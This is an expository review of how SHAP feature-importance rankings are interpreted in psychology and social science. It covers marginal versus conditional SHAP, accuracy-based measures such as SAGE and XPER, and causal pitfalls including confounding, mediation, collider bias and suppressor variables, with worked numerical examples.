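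This argument supports judging models by their predictions, but does not by itself justify treating a ranking as an explanation. Rocca and Yarkoni go further and regard prediction and the building of knowledge as "deeply intertwined". They suggest that psychologists use interpretability techniques (SHAP is one) instead of reading explanations directly from the estimates of oversimplified models.

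Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, objects that researchers often use models optimised for prediction as explanations without considering what they give up. He quotes Yarkoni and Westfall's concession that a biased and psychologically implausible model can often predict better than a more realistic one. The penalty in kernel ridge regression introduces this kind of bias because it smooths the fitted function even when the real relation is less smooth. Del Giudice also notes that a variable may contribute more to prediction merely because researchers measured it with less error. If a survey measures loneliness with twenty questions and family support with one, loneliness may rank higher even if the two matter equally. He accepts that predictive models can sometimes serve as explanations, but wants researchers to justify this case by case.

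Later papers divide along similar lines. In *Choosing explanation over performance*, Thiele, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024) complain that most studies predicting cognitive ability from brain connectivity achieve statistical significance but give little insight into the brain. They want researchers to design such studies with interpretation in mind. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* (2026) discusses competitions to predict people's choices, in which other models substantially outperformed prospect theory, a leading account of decisions under risk. The paper questions what anyone can learn from deeply understanding models that consistently predict badly. It also grants that a complex winning algorithm may contribute little to understanding, and proposes additional competitions that reward explanatory value.

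The dispute is mainly about whether accurate prediction is enough to establish that a SHAP ranking shows what drives behaviour. The argument for this view assumes that the model predicts accurately, so it fails if the model does not.

### Two studies with support vector machines

*Evaluating clinical and neuroimaging predictors for cognitive-behavioral therapy outcome in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2026) used 31 demographic and clinical measures for 119 patients, and brain scans for some of them, to predict the results of therapy. Four models, including a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, were trained to classify who would respond (a fall of at least 35% in the symptom score) and who would reach remission (a final score below 12). With all the clinical measures, the models reached a balanced accuracy of 64% to 66% for remission, where guessing gives 50%, but none did significantly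 better than chance. Predictions of response were at chance level. When the task was to predict the percentage change in symptoms, every model was less accurate than using the mean change as the prediction for every patient.

In the SHAP ranking for remission, the severity of checking and washing compulsions came first, followed by depression, shyness and the baseline scores for compulsions and obsessions. The researchers warn that such rankings "should not be interpreted as evidence of clinically meaningful predictors". Yet when executive functioning came first in a ranking without the OCD scales, they called this "a finding of potential clinical interest".

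Baseline symptom scores ranked among the top predictors of remission but at the bottom for response. The researchers attribute this partly to the definition of remission as a score below 12. A patient who starts at 13 has to improve by only two points, whereas a patient who starts at 30 has to improve by 19. Even if the model had predicted well, the high rank of these scores would be weak evidence of what makes therapy work.

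In another classification study, models did beat chance, but only when predicting extraversion. Wada (2025), in *Personality traits prediction based on eye movements while reading manga*, recorded the eye movements of 51 students as they read a 13-page comic, then used three models to classify each student as low, medium or high on five personality traits. Wada measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's assignments to a level that are correct with the share of people at that level whom it identifies. For extraversion, a ridge classifier (a linear model) scored 0.490, a support vector machine 0.466 and random guessing 0.330.

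Wada computed SHAP values for the support vector machine because the software's ridge classifier did not provide the probabilities needed for the analysis. This was a reasonable choice, since the two models did not differ significantly in accuracy, but the ridge classifier is linear and its coefficients can be read directly. The top predictors were how much the gaze varied vertically and horizontally, and the blink rate. Wada calls pupil response, blink rate and a high rate of fixations (brief stops of the eye) "informative indicators", and links the high fixation rate to extraverts' pursuit of new information.

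On this interpretation, personality influences eye movements, whereas the model predicts personality from eye movements. Blinking differently would not make students more extraverted, so the ranking can at most show which eye movements indicate extraversion. The direction of influence is less obvious with questionnaire scores. Loneliness may lower life satisfaction, but dissatisfied students may also withdraw from their friends, and a model can predict well in either case.

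The sleep-quality study of patients with multiple sclerosis is closer to this report's subject, because one of its three SHAP rankings explains a support vector regression on a continuous score.

### When experimenters set the predictors

According to *Everything Is Prediction* (2026), inferring what an intervention would do from predictive accuracy requires further assumptions, which a study's design can sometimes supply. The case for a causal reading is therefore strongest when researchers set the predictors themselves. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*.

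In a public goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a common fund, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the group. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping the money. In some versions, players can pay to fine one another. Researchers have long disagreed about whether fines make groups better off, because they increase contributions but also destroy money.

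Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 features of the game, including the group size, the number of rounds and whether players could chat. They ran 360 combinations with 7,100 participants, pairing each game that allowed punishment with an otherwise identical one that did not. They chose the first 320 combinations using a procedure that spreads the settings evenly over the possible values, and ran each game once. They then ran 20 new pairs, 8 to 12 times each, to test their models.

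The five models predicted a group's efficiency, defined as its earnings relative to those under full cooperation, when punishment was possible. None of them was a kernel regression. The best was an elastic net, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, with added interactions between pairs of features. It explained 53% of the variance in the new games, compared with 2% for the average forecast of 53 academics and 5% for that of 500 laypeople. No individual forecaster beat the model. However, there were only 20 test pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's advantage over the academics' average just included zero.

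The researchers used both SHAP values and a scrambling test to decide which features mattered. In the test, they scrambled each feature in the new games and measured how much the model's prediction error grew. It grew by 60% for chat, by 18% for whether players had to opt in to contributing or opt out of it, and by 11.5% for the number of rounds. The SHAP values showed the direction of each feature's contribution and how much it varied between games. Chat consistently raised the predicted efficiency.

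This design removes several obstacles to a causal reading. The experimenters decided which groups could chat, so more cooperative groups could not select themselves into chatting. They also spread the settings evenly, so the features should be nearly uncorrelated, and marginal and conditional SHAP should give largely similar values for them. Most of the hybrids that marginal SHAP creates are games that experimenters could run.

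Even so, the SHAP values do not directly measure how each feature changes the effect of punishment. The model's predictors also included one that the experimenters had not set, the efficiency of the matching game without punishment. Suppose chat raised efficiency by 20 percentage points both with and without punishment, and so did not change the effect of punishment. If a simple linear model gave the matching game's efficiency a weight of 0.5, that predictor would account for 10 of the 20 points, and the other 10 would be attributed to chat. Groups that could chat would still have positive SHAP values for it.

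The ranking also depends on the range of games. The number of rounds varied from 1 to 30, and would probably have ranked lower if the experimenters had tried only 10 to 15. Alsobay and colleagues found that longer games made punishment more effective only if players could chat. The number of rounds should therefore matter more among groups that can always talk than it does in their ranking. These points limit how far a causal result generalises. In a survey of loneliness, sleep and family support, the researchers have set none of the predictors, so they would first have to justify a causal reading in some other way.

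### How often researchers draw the inference

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, a related method that fits a simple linear model around a single prediction. SHAP appeared in 91% of the papers. The reviewers judged that 42% of the papers used these explanations to draw conclusions about the data, and that another 15% used ambiguous language.

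| Conclusion about | Example from the reviewed papers |
|---|---|
| Direction | A positive SHAP value means that the variable "has a facilitative effect" on the outcome |
| Relative importance | Feature rankings give policymakers "evidence for strategies to improve" the outcome |
| The top predictors | Positive SHAP values for the top three variables show that increasing them "would lead to larger" outcomes |

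The example about direction is wrong even as a description of the model, since a below-average score can also produce a positive SHAP value. The last example is explicitly causal. Ragodos and colleagues also counted claims about how variables are related in the data, so the 42% does not cover causal claims alone. Leading journals had published 76% of the papers that made either kind of claim, compared with 73% of all the papers in the review. After simulations in which SHAP values often failed to match the true effects, Ragodos and colleagues concluded that researchers should use explanations to propose hypotheses and test those hypotheses by other means.

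Causal language is also common in social science papers that do not use SHAP. In an August 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Calvin Isch, Duncan Watts and colleagues examined 194,631 cross-sectional articles, which measure everything at a single point in time. An average of 46% used causal language in the title or abstract, and the annual rate rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024, according to the paper's abstract as reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences*. Silicon Canals gives the 2024 rate for psychology as 55%.

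The researchers also tested the effect on readers, using 28 real abstracts and 1,105 American graduates. Readers were less inclined to agree that a study provided causal evidence if the abstract used only associational wording or came with a note on the study's limits, but their own summaries changed less. According to Silicon Canals, 71% of those who read an original abstract summarised it in causal terms, compared with 64% of those who also saw the note, a difference that was not statistically significant. About 50% of those who read the associational version still summarised it in causal terms. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, likewise found that people took "X is associated with an increased risk of Y" to mean that X causes Y.

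The word "predict" can also mislead readers. *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences* (2025) cites a review of sports science in which the vast majority of studies that claimed to predict performance, talent or injury had only analysed associations. *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* (2023) used abstracts of two invented studies. One version of each abstract had causal wording, and another used substitutes such as "predicts" for "causes". Both versions ended with the same policy recommendations, which made sense only if the relation was causal. The ambiguous wording could make a study seem better and more relevant to policy. Researchers with a SHAP ranking can likewise write accurately that loneliness predicts life satisfaction, and then recommend a programme to reduce loneliness without having shown that the programme would help.

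## The view that a ranking describes the model or the information in the data

Researchers can interpret a SHAP ranking without claiming that reducing loneliness would make students more satisfied. They can use marginal SHAP to show which predictors the fitted model relies on, or conditional SHAP to show which predictors carry information about the model's prediction, given how the predictors are related in the population. Supporters of each method have argued that the other gives wrong answers. Their disagreement is easiest to see with two predictors that are always equal.

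### Two equal predictors

Suppose a survey asks students whether they live alone, and the university's housing records also show this. Both predictors are 1 for yes and 0 for no, they agree for every student, and half of the students live alone. The model repeats the survey answer, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and the average prediction is 0.5. For a student who lives alone, the prediction is 1, so the two SHAP values must add up to 0.5, the difference between the prediction and the average.

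Under marginal SHAP, learning the survey answer raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1, whether or not the housing record is known. Learning only the record leaves it at 0.5, because the method still fills in the survey answer from the whole sample. The survey answer therefore gets 0.5 and the record gets 0. Under conditional SHAP, the record reveals the survey answer. Whichever predictor comes first raises the expected prediction by 0.5, and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each 0.25.

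Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used this example to argue that conditional SHAP is mistaken. If someone changed the housing record in the data file, the prediction would stay the same, so the record cannot be partly responsible for it. They distinguished a student's true characteristics from the inputs that a researcher feeds to the model. Changing one input, for example through a typing error, leaves the other inputs as they were, so the method should fill these in without regard to the changed value. This argument needs no assumptions about what causes what among students, so it gives marginal SHAP values no causal meaning outside the model.

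The dummy player axiom requires a SHAP value of zero only for a feature that never changes the value function v(S). Under conditional SHAP, the housing record does change v(S), so the axiom does not require its SHAP value to be zero.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that marginal SHAP can give different explanations for models that behave identically on real data. In the example, x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂ give every student the same prediction as x₁:

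| Model | Marginal SHAP (survey answer, housing record) | Conditional SHAP (survey answer, housing record) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 1, −0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The marginal SHAP values differ between the formulas because they depend on predictions for students whose answer and record disagree. The data include no such students, so they give no reason to prefer one formula over the others. Conditional SHAP uses only combinations of predictor values that occur. Frye and colleagues say its values represent the model's dependence on the "information content" of each predictor, rather than the model's algebraic dependence on it.

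They showed that this can matter in practice with a neural network that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same predictions for 98.5% of people, but its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero. The conditional values were similar for both models. An auditor using marginal SHAP could therefore conclude that sex no longer mattered, even though the model treated men and women almost exactly as before.

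Most of the experiments in this dispute cannot settle it, because the researchers scored the methods against an answer that assumed their own view. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took a predictor's true contribution to be its slope times the person's distance from the mean, which is the marginal SHAP value. Aas and colleagues warned that assuming independent predictors "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model, but they measured error as distance from the conditional SHAP values.

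Frye and colleagues compared marginal and conditional SHAP values with the results of retraining. They predicted whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs, and fitted a separate random forest to each of the 1,024 possible groups of predictors. They then used the Shapley formula to divide the gain in accuracy among the ten drugs. The results agreed with conditional values computed from a single forest, but not with marginal values. This agreement is expected if the forest predicts well, because the conditional v(S) of a perfectly accurate model is the best possible prediction of the outcome from the predictors in S alone. If a model predicts poorly, conditional SHAP values still describe the information that the predictors carry about its prediction, but not necessarily about the outcome.

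Another of their tests, which is harder to dismiss, used generated data with twenty noisy measurements of one hidden yes/no state, plus a few outliers in which the first five measurements contradicted the rest. An isolation forest, a method for detecting unusual cases, identified every outlier, but marginal SHAP failed to rank the five contradictory measurements highest for at least a quarter of the outliers, and for two-thirds when the measurements were noisiest. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. Marginal SHAP failed because many of its hybrids combined measurements of opposite states, so the model treated them as outliers.

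### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, proposed that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP should depend on the purpose. They recommended marginal SHAP, which is "true to the model", for finding out how a particular model behaves, and conditional SHAP, which is "true to the data", for using the model to learn about the world.

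Their example of the first purpose was a loan applicant who wants a better score. They fitted a logistic regression to data from a lending website and ranked each applicant's characteristics by SHAP value. They then set the top-ranked characteristics to their averages, one after another, and recorded how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much further with the marginal ranking. But the test had to favour marginal SHAP, because setting a predictor to its mean in a logistic regression changes the log odds by exactly that predictor's marginal SHAP value. The result shows that marginal SHAP identifies which entries on the form affect the score, but not that a real change in one entry, such as income, would leave the others as they were.

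For the second purpose, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the others. Marginal SHAP gives no credit to a dropped gene, even if it is one of the 40. Conditional SHAP gives it some, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 at every position. When they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated predictors, marginal SHAP did about as well as conditional SHAP had on the lasso, and took seconds instead of six hours.

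Kernel ridge regression with a common bandwidth is like the elastic net in that two identical predictors, such as the duplicated stress questionnaire, get equal values under both marginal and conditional SHAP. Marginal and conditional SHAP can differ again if the researcher tunes a separate bandwidth for each predictor, since a very large bandwidth for one copy effectively removes it. They will usually also differ for scales that are correlated but not identical, such as loneliness and anxiety.

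Conditional SHAP can rank a predictor that the model was never given. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 Americans from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and then included body mass index in the explanation. Body mass index received conditional SHAP values, and the relative importance of the other predictors fell. This is reasonable if the question is which variables carry information about the predictions, because body mass index overlaps with waist circumference. However, the ranking then depends on which variables the researcher includes in the explanation.

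Two of Janzing's co-authors later moved towards the view that a ranking describes the information in the data. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) still regard intervening on inputs as the right way to fix known predictors, but they disregard the model's behaviour outside the region where data occur. In the example with two equal predictors, this leaves only students whose survey answer matches their record. The record then determines the answer, and each predictor gets 0.25. The compromise avoids relying on unrealistic combinations of inputs, but it gives credit to an input that the model does not use, which was Janzing and colleagues' original objection.

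Researchers have still not settled on either the conditional or the marginal version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version "standard" in the field, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most commonly used software packages use the marginal version. *shapr* attributes the continued use of marginal SHAP to simpler computation and convenient software. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) agrees with Chen and colleagues that the conditional version is the relevant one for questions about information in the data. Sarpong and Commey think the question of which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, and they want papers to report the value function they used.

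This advice matters for behavioural research because the software's default often determines which SHAP values researchers report. KernelSHAP gives marginal values by default, and these support claims about the model but not the claim that the top-ranked scales are the most informative about life satisfaction.

### Dividing predictions and dividing accuracy

Both versions of SHAP divide up predictions without measuring their accuracy. If a researcher randomly reassigns the life satisfaction scores among the students and fits the model again, the predictors will have only chance correlations with the outcome, but the model will still fit them. In a linear regression with thirty independent predictors on a common scale, the longest SHAP bar would typically be more than three times as long as the middle one. A kernel regression can produce an equally clear ranking. Cross-validation will usually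 select a heavy penalty, which shortens all the bars but still leaves them ranked.

Other measures use the true outcomes and divide up accuracy instead. Permutation importance uses the same scrambling as Fisher and colleagues' measure of model reliance, but takes the increase in error instead of the ratio. With L(y, f(x)) for the error of a prediction, such as the squared difference, it is

PIⱼ = E[ L(y, f(x with xⱼ scrambled)) ] − E[ L(y, f(x)) ]

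Leaving a predictor out and refitting, which statisticians call LOCO (leave one covariate out), compares the model with a new model f₋ⱼ trained without predictor j. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) defines it as the difference in error on new data:

LOCOⱼ = E[ L(y, f₋ⱼ(x₋ⱼ)) ] − E[ L(y, f(x)) ]

SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) applies the Shapley formula to the reduction in error:

v(S) = E[ L(y, f_∅) ] − E[ L(y, f_S(x_S)) ]

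Here f_S is the expected prediction when only the predictors in S are known, and f_∅ is the baseline. As with SHAP, the researcher must choose between marginal and conditional filling-in. According to *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026), the theory calls for the conditional version, but researchers typically use the marginal one because exact conditional sampling is intractable.

XPER (eXplainable PERformance) comes from Hué, Hurlin and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance*. It also uses the Shapley formula, with

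v(S) = E_{y, x_S} E_{x_S̄} [ G(y, f(x_S, x_S̄)) ]

where G is a person's contribution to a measure of accuracy such as R². SAGE averages the predictions for the hybrids and then scores the average, whereas XPER scores each hybrid's prediction and averages the scores. XPER's baseline is the accuracy the model would have if the outcome were unrelated to all the predictors.

The measures give different results even in the example of the two equal predictors. Suppose the outcome is 1 for students who live alone and 0 for the others, so the model x₁ is always right, and error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome.

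| Measure | Survey answer | Housing record |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.5 | 0 |
| Leaving out and refitting | 0 | 0 |
| SAGE, marginal | 0.25 | 0 |
| SAGE, conditional | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| XPER | 0.5 | 0 |

Permutation importance has the same weakness as marginal SHAP, because scrambling one of two correlated predictors creates off-support points. The model 2x₁ − x₂ would make exactly the same predictions for real students, but the importance of the survey answer would rise from 0.5 to 2. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that this makes correlated predictors look too important in random forests and neural networks, which must extrapolate at the scrambled points. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives retired children as an example of such points, and reports that restricted scrambling identifies the variables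 that generated the data much more reliably than unrestricted scrambling.

Refitting avoids these hybrids, but it measures only what a predictor adds to the others. Both predictors therefore get zero, because the refitted model can use one in place of the other. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (2020) describes the same pattern for highly correlated predictors in general. The model would lose all its accuracy if both were removed, so the zeros do not mean that living alone is irrelevant. With a few hundred participants, refitting a kernel ridge regression thirty times takes little computation, but the researcher should choose the bandwidth and penalty again each time, since removing a scale changes every distance.

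Hué and colleagues object that a model refitted without a relevant predictor may be misspecified, which would make its accuracy a poor basis for dividing the full model's accuracy among the predictors. This is a good reason not to use refitting to explain a particular model. It matters less to a psychologist who wants to know whether a new loneliness scale improves predictions beyond the existing questionnaires, because answering that question requires knowing how accurate the best model without the scale is.

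A researcher can also scramble a predictor only among people with similar values on the other predictors. In the example, this again gives zero for both predictors. Ewald and colleagues consider both this method and refitting suitable for finding information beyond the other predictors, but think it unclear which is better in practice. Scrambling in this way requires a model of how one predictor depends on the rest, while refitting requires a new model of the outcome. Conditional SAGE requires more modelling because, as in conditional SHAP, the researcher must model the dependence between predictors for every group of predictors.

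Marginal SAGE gives the housing record zero, although the record matches the outcome perfectly. Ewald and colleagues linked marginal SAGE, under strong assumptions, to whether a predictor is associated with the outcome on its own. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) disputes this link, because a predictor that the model ignores gets zero however strongly it is associated with the outcome. The paper therefore calls direct comparisons of marginal and conditional SAGE "not meaningful".

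XPER fills in unknown predictors from the whole sample, so it depends on off-support points too. Its advantage over SHAP is easiest to see in a linear regression with uncorrelated predictors. Hué and colleagues show that a predictor's contribution to R² is then

φⱼ = 2βⱼ Cov(y, xⱼ) / Var(y)

with the covariance computed on new data. If a model has fitted a chance correlation, this covariance will be close to zero and so will the contribution, whereas the SHAP bar depends only on the slope and the spread of the predictor.

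The two measures also differed for a model that predicted better than chance. Hué and colleagues trained boosted trees to forecast defaults on 7,440 car loans. The model reached an AUC of 0.75 on new borrowers (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The loan amount accounted for about 40% of the gain over chance under XPER but 28% of the total SHAP importance. The car's price had a share more than twice as large under SHAP as under XPER. It changed the predictions considerably but improved their accuracy comparatively little.

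### An audit of eight versions

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of value function matters to the people who use the explanations. They compared eight versions of Shapley values, including marginal and conditional SHAP. One version replaced every unknown predictor with zero. Another, called joint-marginal, drew each unknown predictor separately, ignoring even the correlations among the unknown ones. The researchers left out causal versions because of the assumptions and computing time these require. The models were logistic regressions and boosted trees, trained on five datasets about maternal health, credit, income and card fraud.

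The marginal and joint-marginal versions largely agreed on the order of the predictors. Conditional SHAP gave a different order and spread credit over more predictors, and the version with zeros matched none of these three. The researchers attribute the differences to the definitions. However, they approximated all the values with neural networks, which were less accurate for conditional SHAP. For conditional SHAP, the networks identified the same top predictor as a more thorough calculation in 63% of cases, compared with 80% for marginal SHAP. Approximation error may therefore explain part of the disagreement.

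In the second part of the study, 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. They saw the model's risk score and the case data, usually with a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The ratios for correct decisions and confidence are relative to cases shown without an explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

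| Version | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Unknown predictors set to zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |

None of the eight versions significantly improved decisions, but the estimates are imprecise. For conditional SHAP, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.4, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible. Participants' confidence and their ratings of clarity are poor grounds for choosing a value function. Confidence rose most with conditional SHAP, without a corresponding gain in accuracy, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that such explanations may encourage people to rely too much on a model. Participants found the joint-marginal version clearest, although it ignores more of the correlations between predictors than the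 others in the table, except the one with zeros.

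## The view that causal structure must come first

For a given model and dataset, neither marginal nor conditional SHAP values depend on whether stress disturbs sleep, bad sleep causes stress, or something else causes both. Several researchers therefore argue that one must make assumptions about the causal relations among the variables before any ranking of predictors can support advice about what to change.

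The problem can arise even with a single predictor, as with loneliness and life satisfaction. *Towards Personalised Mood Prediction and Explanation for Depression from Biophysical Data* likewise points out that explaining a model cannot settle whether anxiety causes depression or depression causes anxiety. In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Buijsman cites technical results showing that standard predictive models cannot support causal inference, although models built for that purpose can.

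A model with several predictors can be misleading in several ways at once. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) simulated data on 20,000 hospital patients and used boosted trees to predict kidney disease from smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions. The model predicted well on new data, with an AUC of 0.80, but its SHAP plot was misleading about the causal roles of smoking, age and insulin, each for a different reason.

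### Four causal structures

A common cause makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. In the kidney simulation, diabetes caused both kidney disease and insulin prescriptions, but the model's data did not include diabetes. Insulin ranked first although it had no effect on kidney disease, and patients who stopped taking it would probably have become sicker. The same problem can arise with a student survey. Suppose insomnia leads students to take sleeping pills and also lowers their life satisfaction, and the survey covers pills but not insomnia. The model will use pills as a sign of insomnia, and pills may rank high with negative SHAP values even if they help the students who take them.

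A mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect. Suppose family support raises life satisfaction only by reducing loneliness. If one standard deviation more support reduces loneliness by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of loneliness lowers satisfaction by 6 points, then raising support by one standard deviation would raise satisfaction by 3 points. But once a model has a student's loneliness score, the support score adds no information, so the best prediction depends on loneliness alone and marginal SHAP gives support a value of zero for every student. Conditional SHAP gives support half of the indirect contribution, or +1.5 points for a student whose support is one standard deviation above the mean. In the kidney simulation, smoking caused kidney disease by raising blood pressure, yet it came last in the ranking.

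Mediation is also a reason one model can rarely provide a causal ranking of all its predictors. A researcher has to leave loneliness out of the model to estimate the total effect of family support, but has to include support to estimate the effect of loneliness if support also affects satisfaction in other ways. Carriero and colleagues point out that the assumptions needed for a causal estimate typically hold for at most one variable in a model. The same mistake in ordinary regression, treating every coefficient as a causal effect, is known as the Table 2 fallacy.

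Selecting people by a common effect of two variables creates a false association between them. Suppose half of all students have exam anxiety, half are dissatisfied with their lives, and the two problems are unrelated. Students with either problem go to the counselling service and nobody else does. In a survey of the service's clients, everyone without exam anxiety will be dissatisfied, since that is the only other reason to be there, but only half of the anxious clients will be. A model with exam anxiety as its one predictor gives a probability of dissatisfaction of 1 for clients without anxiety and 0.5 for clients with it, and the average across all clients is 0.67. The SHAP value of exam anxiety is therefore +0.33 for the first group and −0.17 for the second, as if anxiety protected people from dissatisfaction. The predictions are accurate for the service's clients, but the pattern does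 not hold for students in general. In the kidney simulation, both age and kidney disease put people in hospital. Age increased the risk of kidney disease, but among hospital patients the model predicted a lower risk for older people.

Researchers can introduce the same bias by including a common effect as a predictor. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, simulated patients whose diabetes risk rose with body mass index. When the predictors also included two measures of blood sugar, which depend on both body mass and diabetes, a high body mass index tended to get a negative Shapley value.

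This bias can give a high rank to a suppressor, a predictor that improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another predictor, without itself being related to the outcome. Suppose a questionnaire score G rises with a person's depression, Y, and also with C, the person's tendency to agree with any statement. Y and C are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and there is no other source of error:

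G = Y + C

The best prediction of depression is then

f(G, C) = G − C

which is right for everyone. From G alone, the best prediction is G/2, which explains half of the variance in depression. C alone explains none, yet adding it to G raises the explained variance from 50% to 100%.

By the linear formula, the marginal SHAP values are G for the questionnaire score and −C for the tendency to agree. For normally distributed variables, the average absolute value is about 0.80 times the standard deviation, which is √2 for G and 1 for C, so the bars are 1.13 and 0.80. C neither causes depression nor correlates with it, and G is an effect of depression. But a reader might conclude from the bars that agreeing with statements protects people from depression, and that it matters almost three-quarters as much as the top predictor. Teaching people to answer questionnaires more critically would lower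 some scores without changing their depression. A kernel regression with enough data would come close to G − C for scores that occur in the sample, so it would rank the predictors similarly.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) proved that most of the explanation methods they examined give the suppressor some importance in a classification problem of this kind. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had found the same problem in a benchmark of popular methods. Both papers count this as an error because they require an important predictor to be statistically associated with the outcome. That requirement doesn't suit a researcher who wants to know which inputs the model relies on, or which of them improve its predictions, because C is one of those inputs. The researcher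 would be wrong, however, to infer a relation between C and depression from C's importance.

Wilming and colleagues also describe how to detect the suppressor in their problem by computing the covariance of each predictor with the model's predictions. In the questionnaire example, the covariance is 1 for G and 0 for C. These covariances do not show that G is an effect of depression rather than a cause.

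### Adjusting for other causes

Dillon and colleagues, who include SHAP's lead author, Scott Lundberg, simulated subscription renewals using a combination of several of these structures. They knew the true effects because they could set a predictor to a chosen value for all 10,000 customers and rerun the simulation. They plotted these effects against the SHAP values.

| Predictor | Predicted renewal when the predictor is higher | True effect of raising it | Reason for the result |
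|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising spend | Higher | None | Heavy users and customers with a recent upgrade saw more advertising and renewed more often |
| Discount | Lower | Small increase | Customers with less need for the product got larger discounts and renewed less often |
| Bugs reported | Higher | None | Customers with more need for the product reported more bugs and renewed more often |
| Sales calls | Higher, but by too little | Increase | Part of the effect went through another predictor, the number of interactions with the customer |
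| Regional economy | Higher | Increase | No other variable affected both the economy and renewal |

A manager would probably notice that the advice to introduce more bugs was wrong. The finding about advertising is more dangerous because it sounds plausible, and the company might have discovered the mistake only after spending the money. Dillon and colleagues write that predictors as independent as the regional economy are uncommon unless the data contain experiments.

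For advertising, they could correct the result with double machine learning, a method that estimates the effect of one chosen variable T on an outcome Y. The researcher first lists the variables W that might affect both. One model then predicts T from W, and another predicts Y from W. The last step is a regression of what the second model failed to predict on what the first failed to predict. In the simplest case, the estimated effect is the slope

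θ = Cov(Y − Ŷ(W), T − T̂(W)) / Var(T − T̂(W))

where Ŷ(W) and T̂(W) are the two predictions. If advertising causes renewals, customers who saw more of it than their usage and upgrades would suggest should also renew more often than expected. A kernel regression can supply both predictions, so researchers can keep the flexible model and drop the causal reading of its ranking. In the simulation, the method found no evidence that advertising affected renewal (p = 0.85). A high p-value alone would not prove that an effect is absent, but here the true effect was zero.

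The same method failed for discounts. Dillon and colleagues controlled for all the other measured predictors and still got a large negative effect, because none of these predictors fully captured how much a customer needed the product. No adjustment can remove the influence of an unmeasured common cause. The researchers recommend randomised experiments in such cases, or methods that use partial randomness. For example, a university could randomly choose which students to invite to a social programme and compare the life satisfaction of invited and uninvited students, even if some invitees do not attend.

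Double machine learning also depends on the choice of control variables. To capture the whole effect of sales calls, the researcher must leave the interactions that the calls produce out of the controls. Dillon and colleagues say it is generally safer to control for a variable when in doubt, because a missing control tends to produce effects that do not exist, while an unnecessary one tends to hide or split up real effects.

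This advice fails in the questionnaire example. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the effect of C on depression (Y) and controls for G. The part of C that G does not predict is C − G/2, which equals (C − Y)/2. The corresponding part of depression is (Y − C)/2, so the slope is −1. The researcher would conclude that each extra point on C lowers depression by a full point, although the true effect is zero, and a larger sample would only make them more confident. To avoid this error, the researcher has to know that G is an effect of depression.

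Shapley values can also be useful after a researcher has chosen the causal effect to study. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) uses them to measure the strength of confounding, which it distinguishes from the question of which variables make an effect larger for some people than for others.

### Shapley values that use a causal graph

Double machine learning estimates one effect at a time. Other researchers want to keep a Shapley value for every predictor and build causal assumptions into the calculation. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, replaced the value function with

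v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The notation do(X_S = x_S) means that someone sets the predictors in S to the student's values, instead of observing them. The method then fills in the unknown predictors with the values they would have after this intervention. For example, setting a student's stress score changes the predictors that stress affects, but not those that affect stress.

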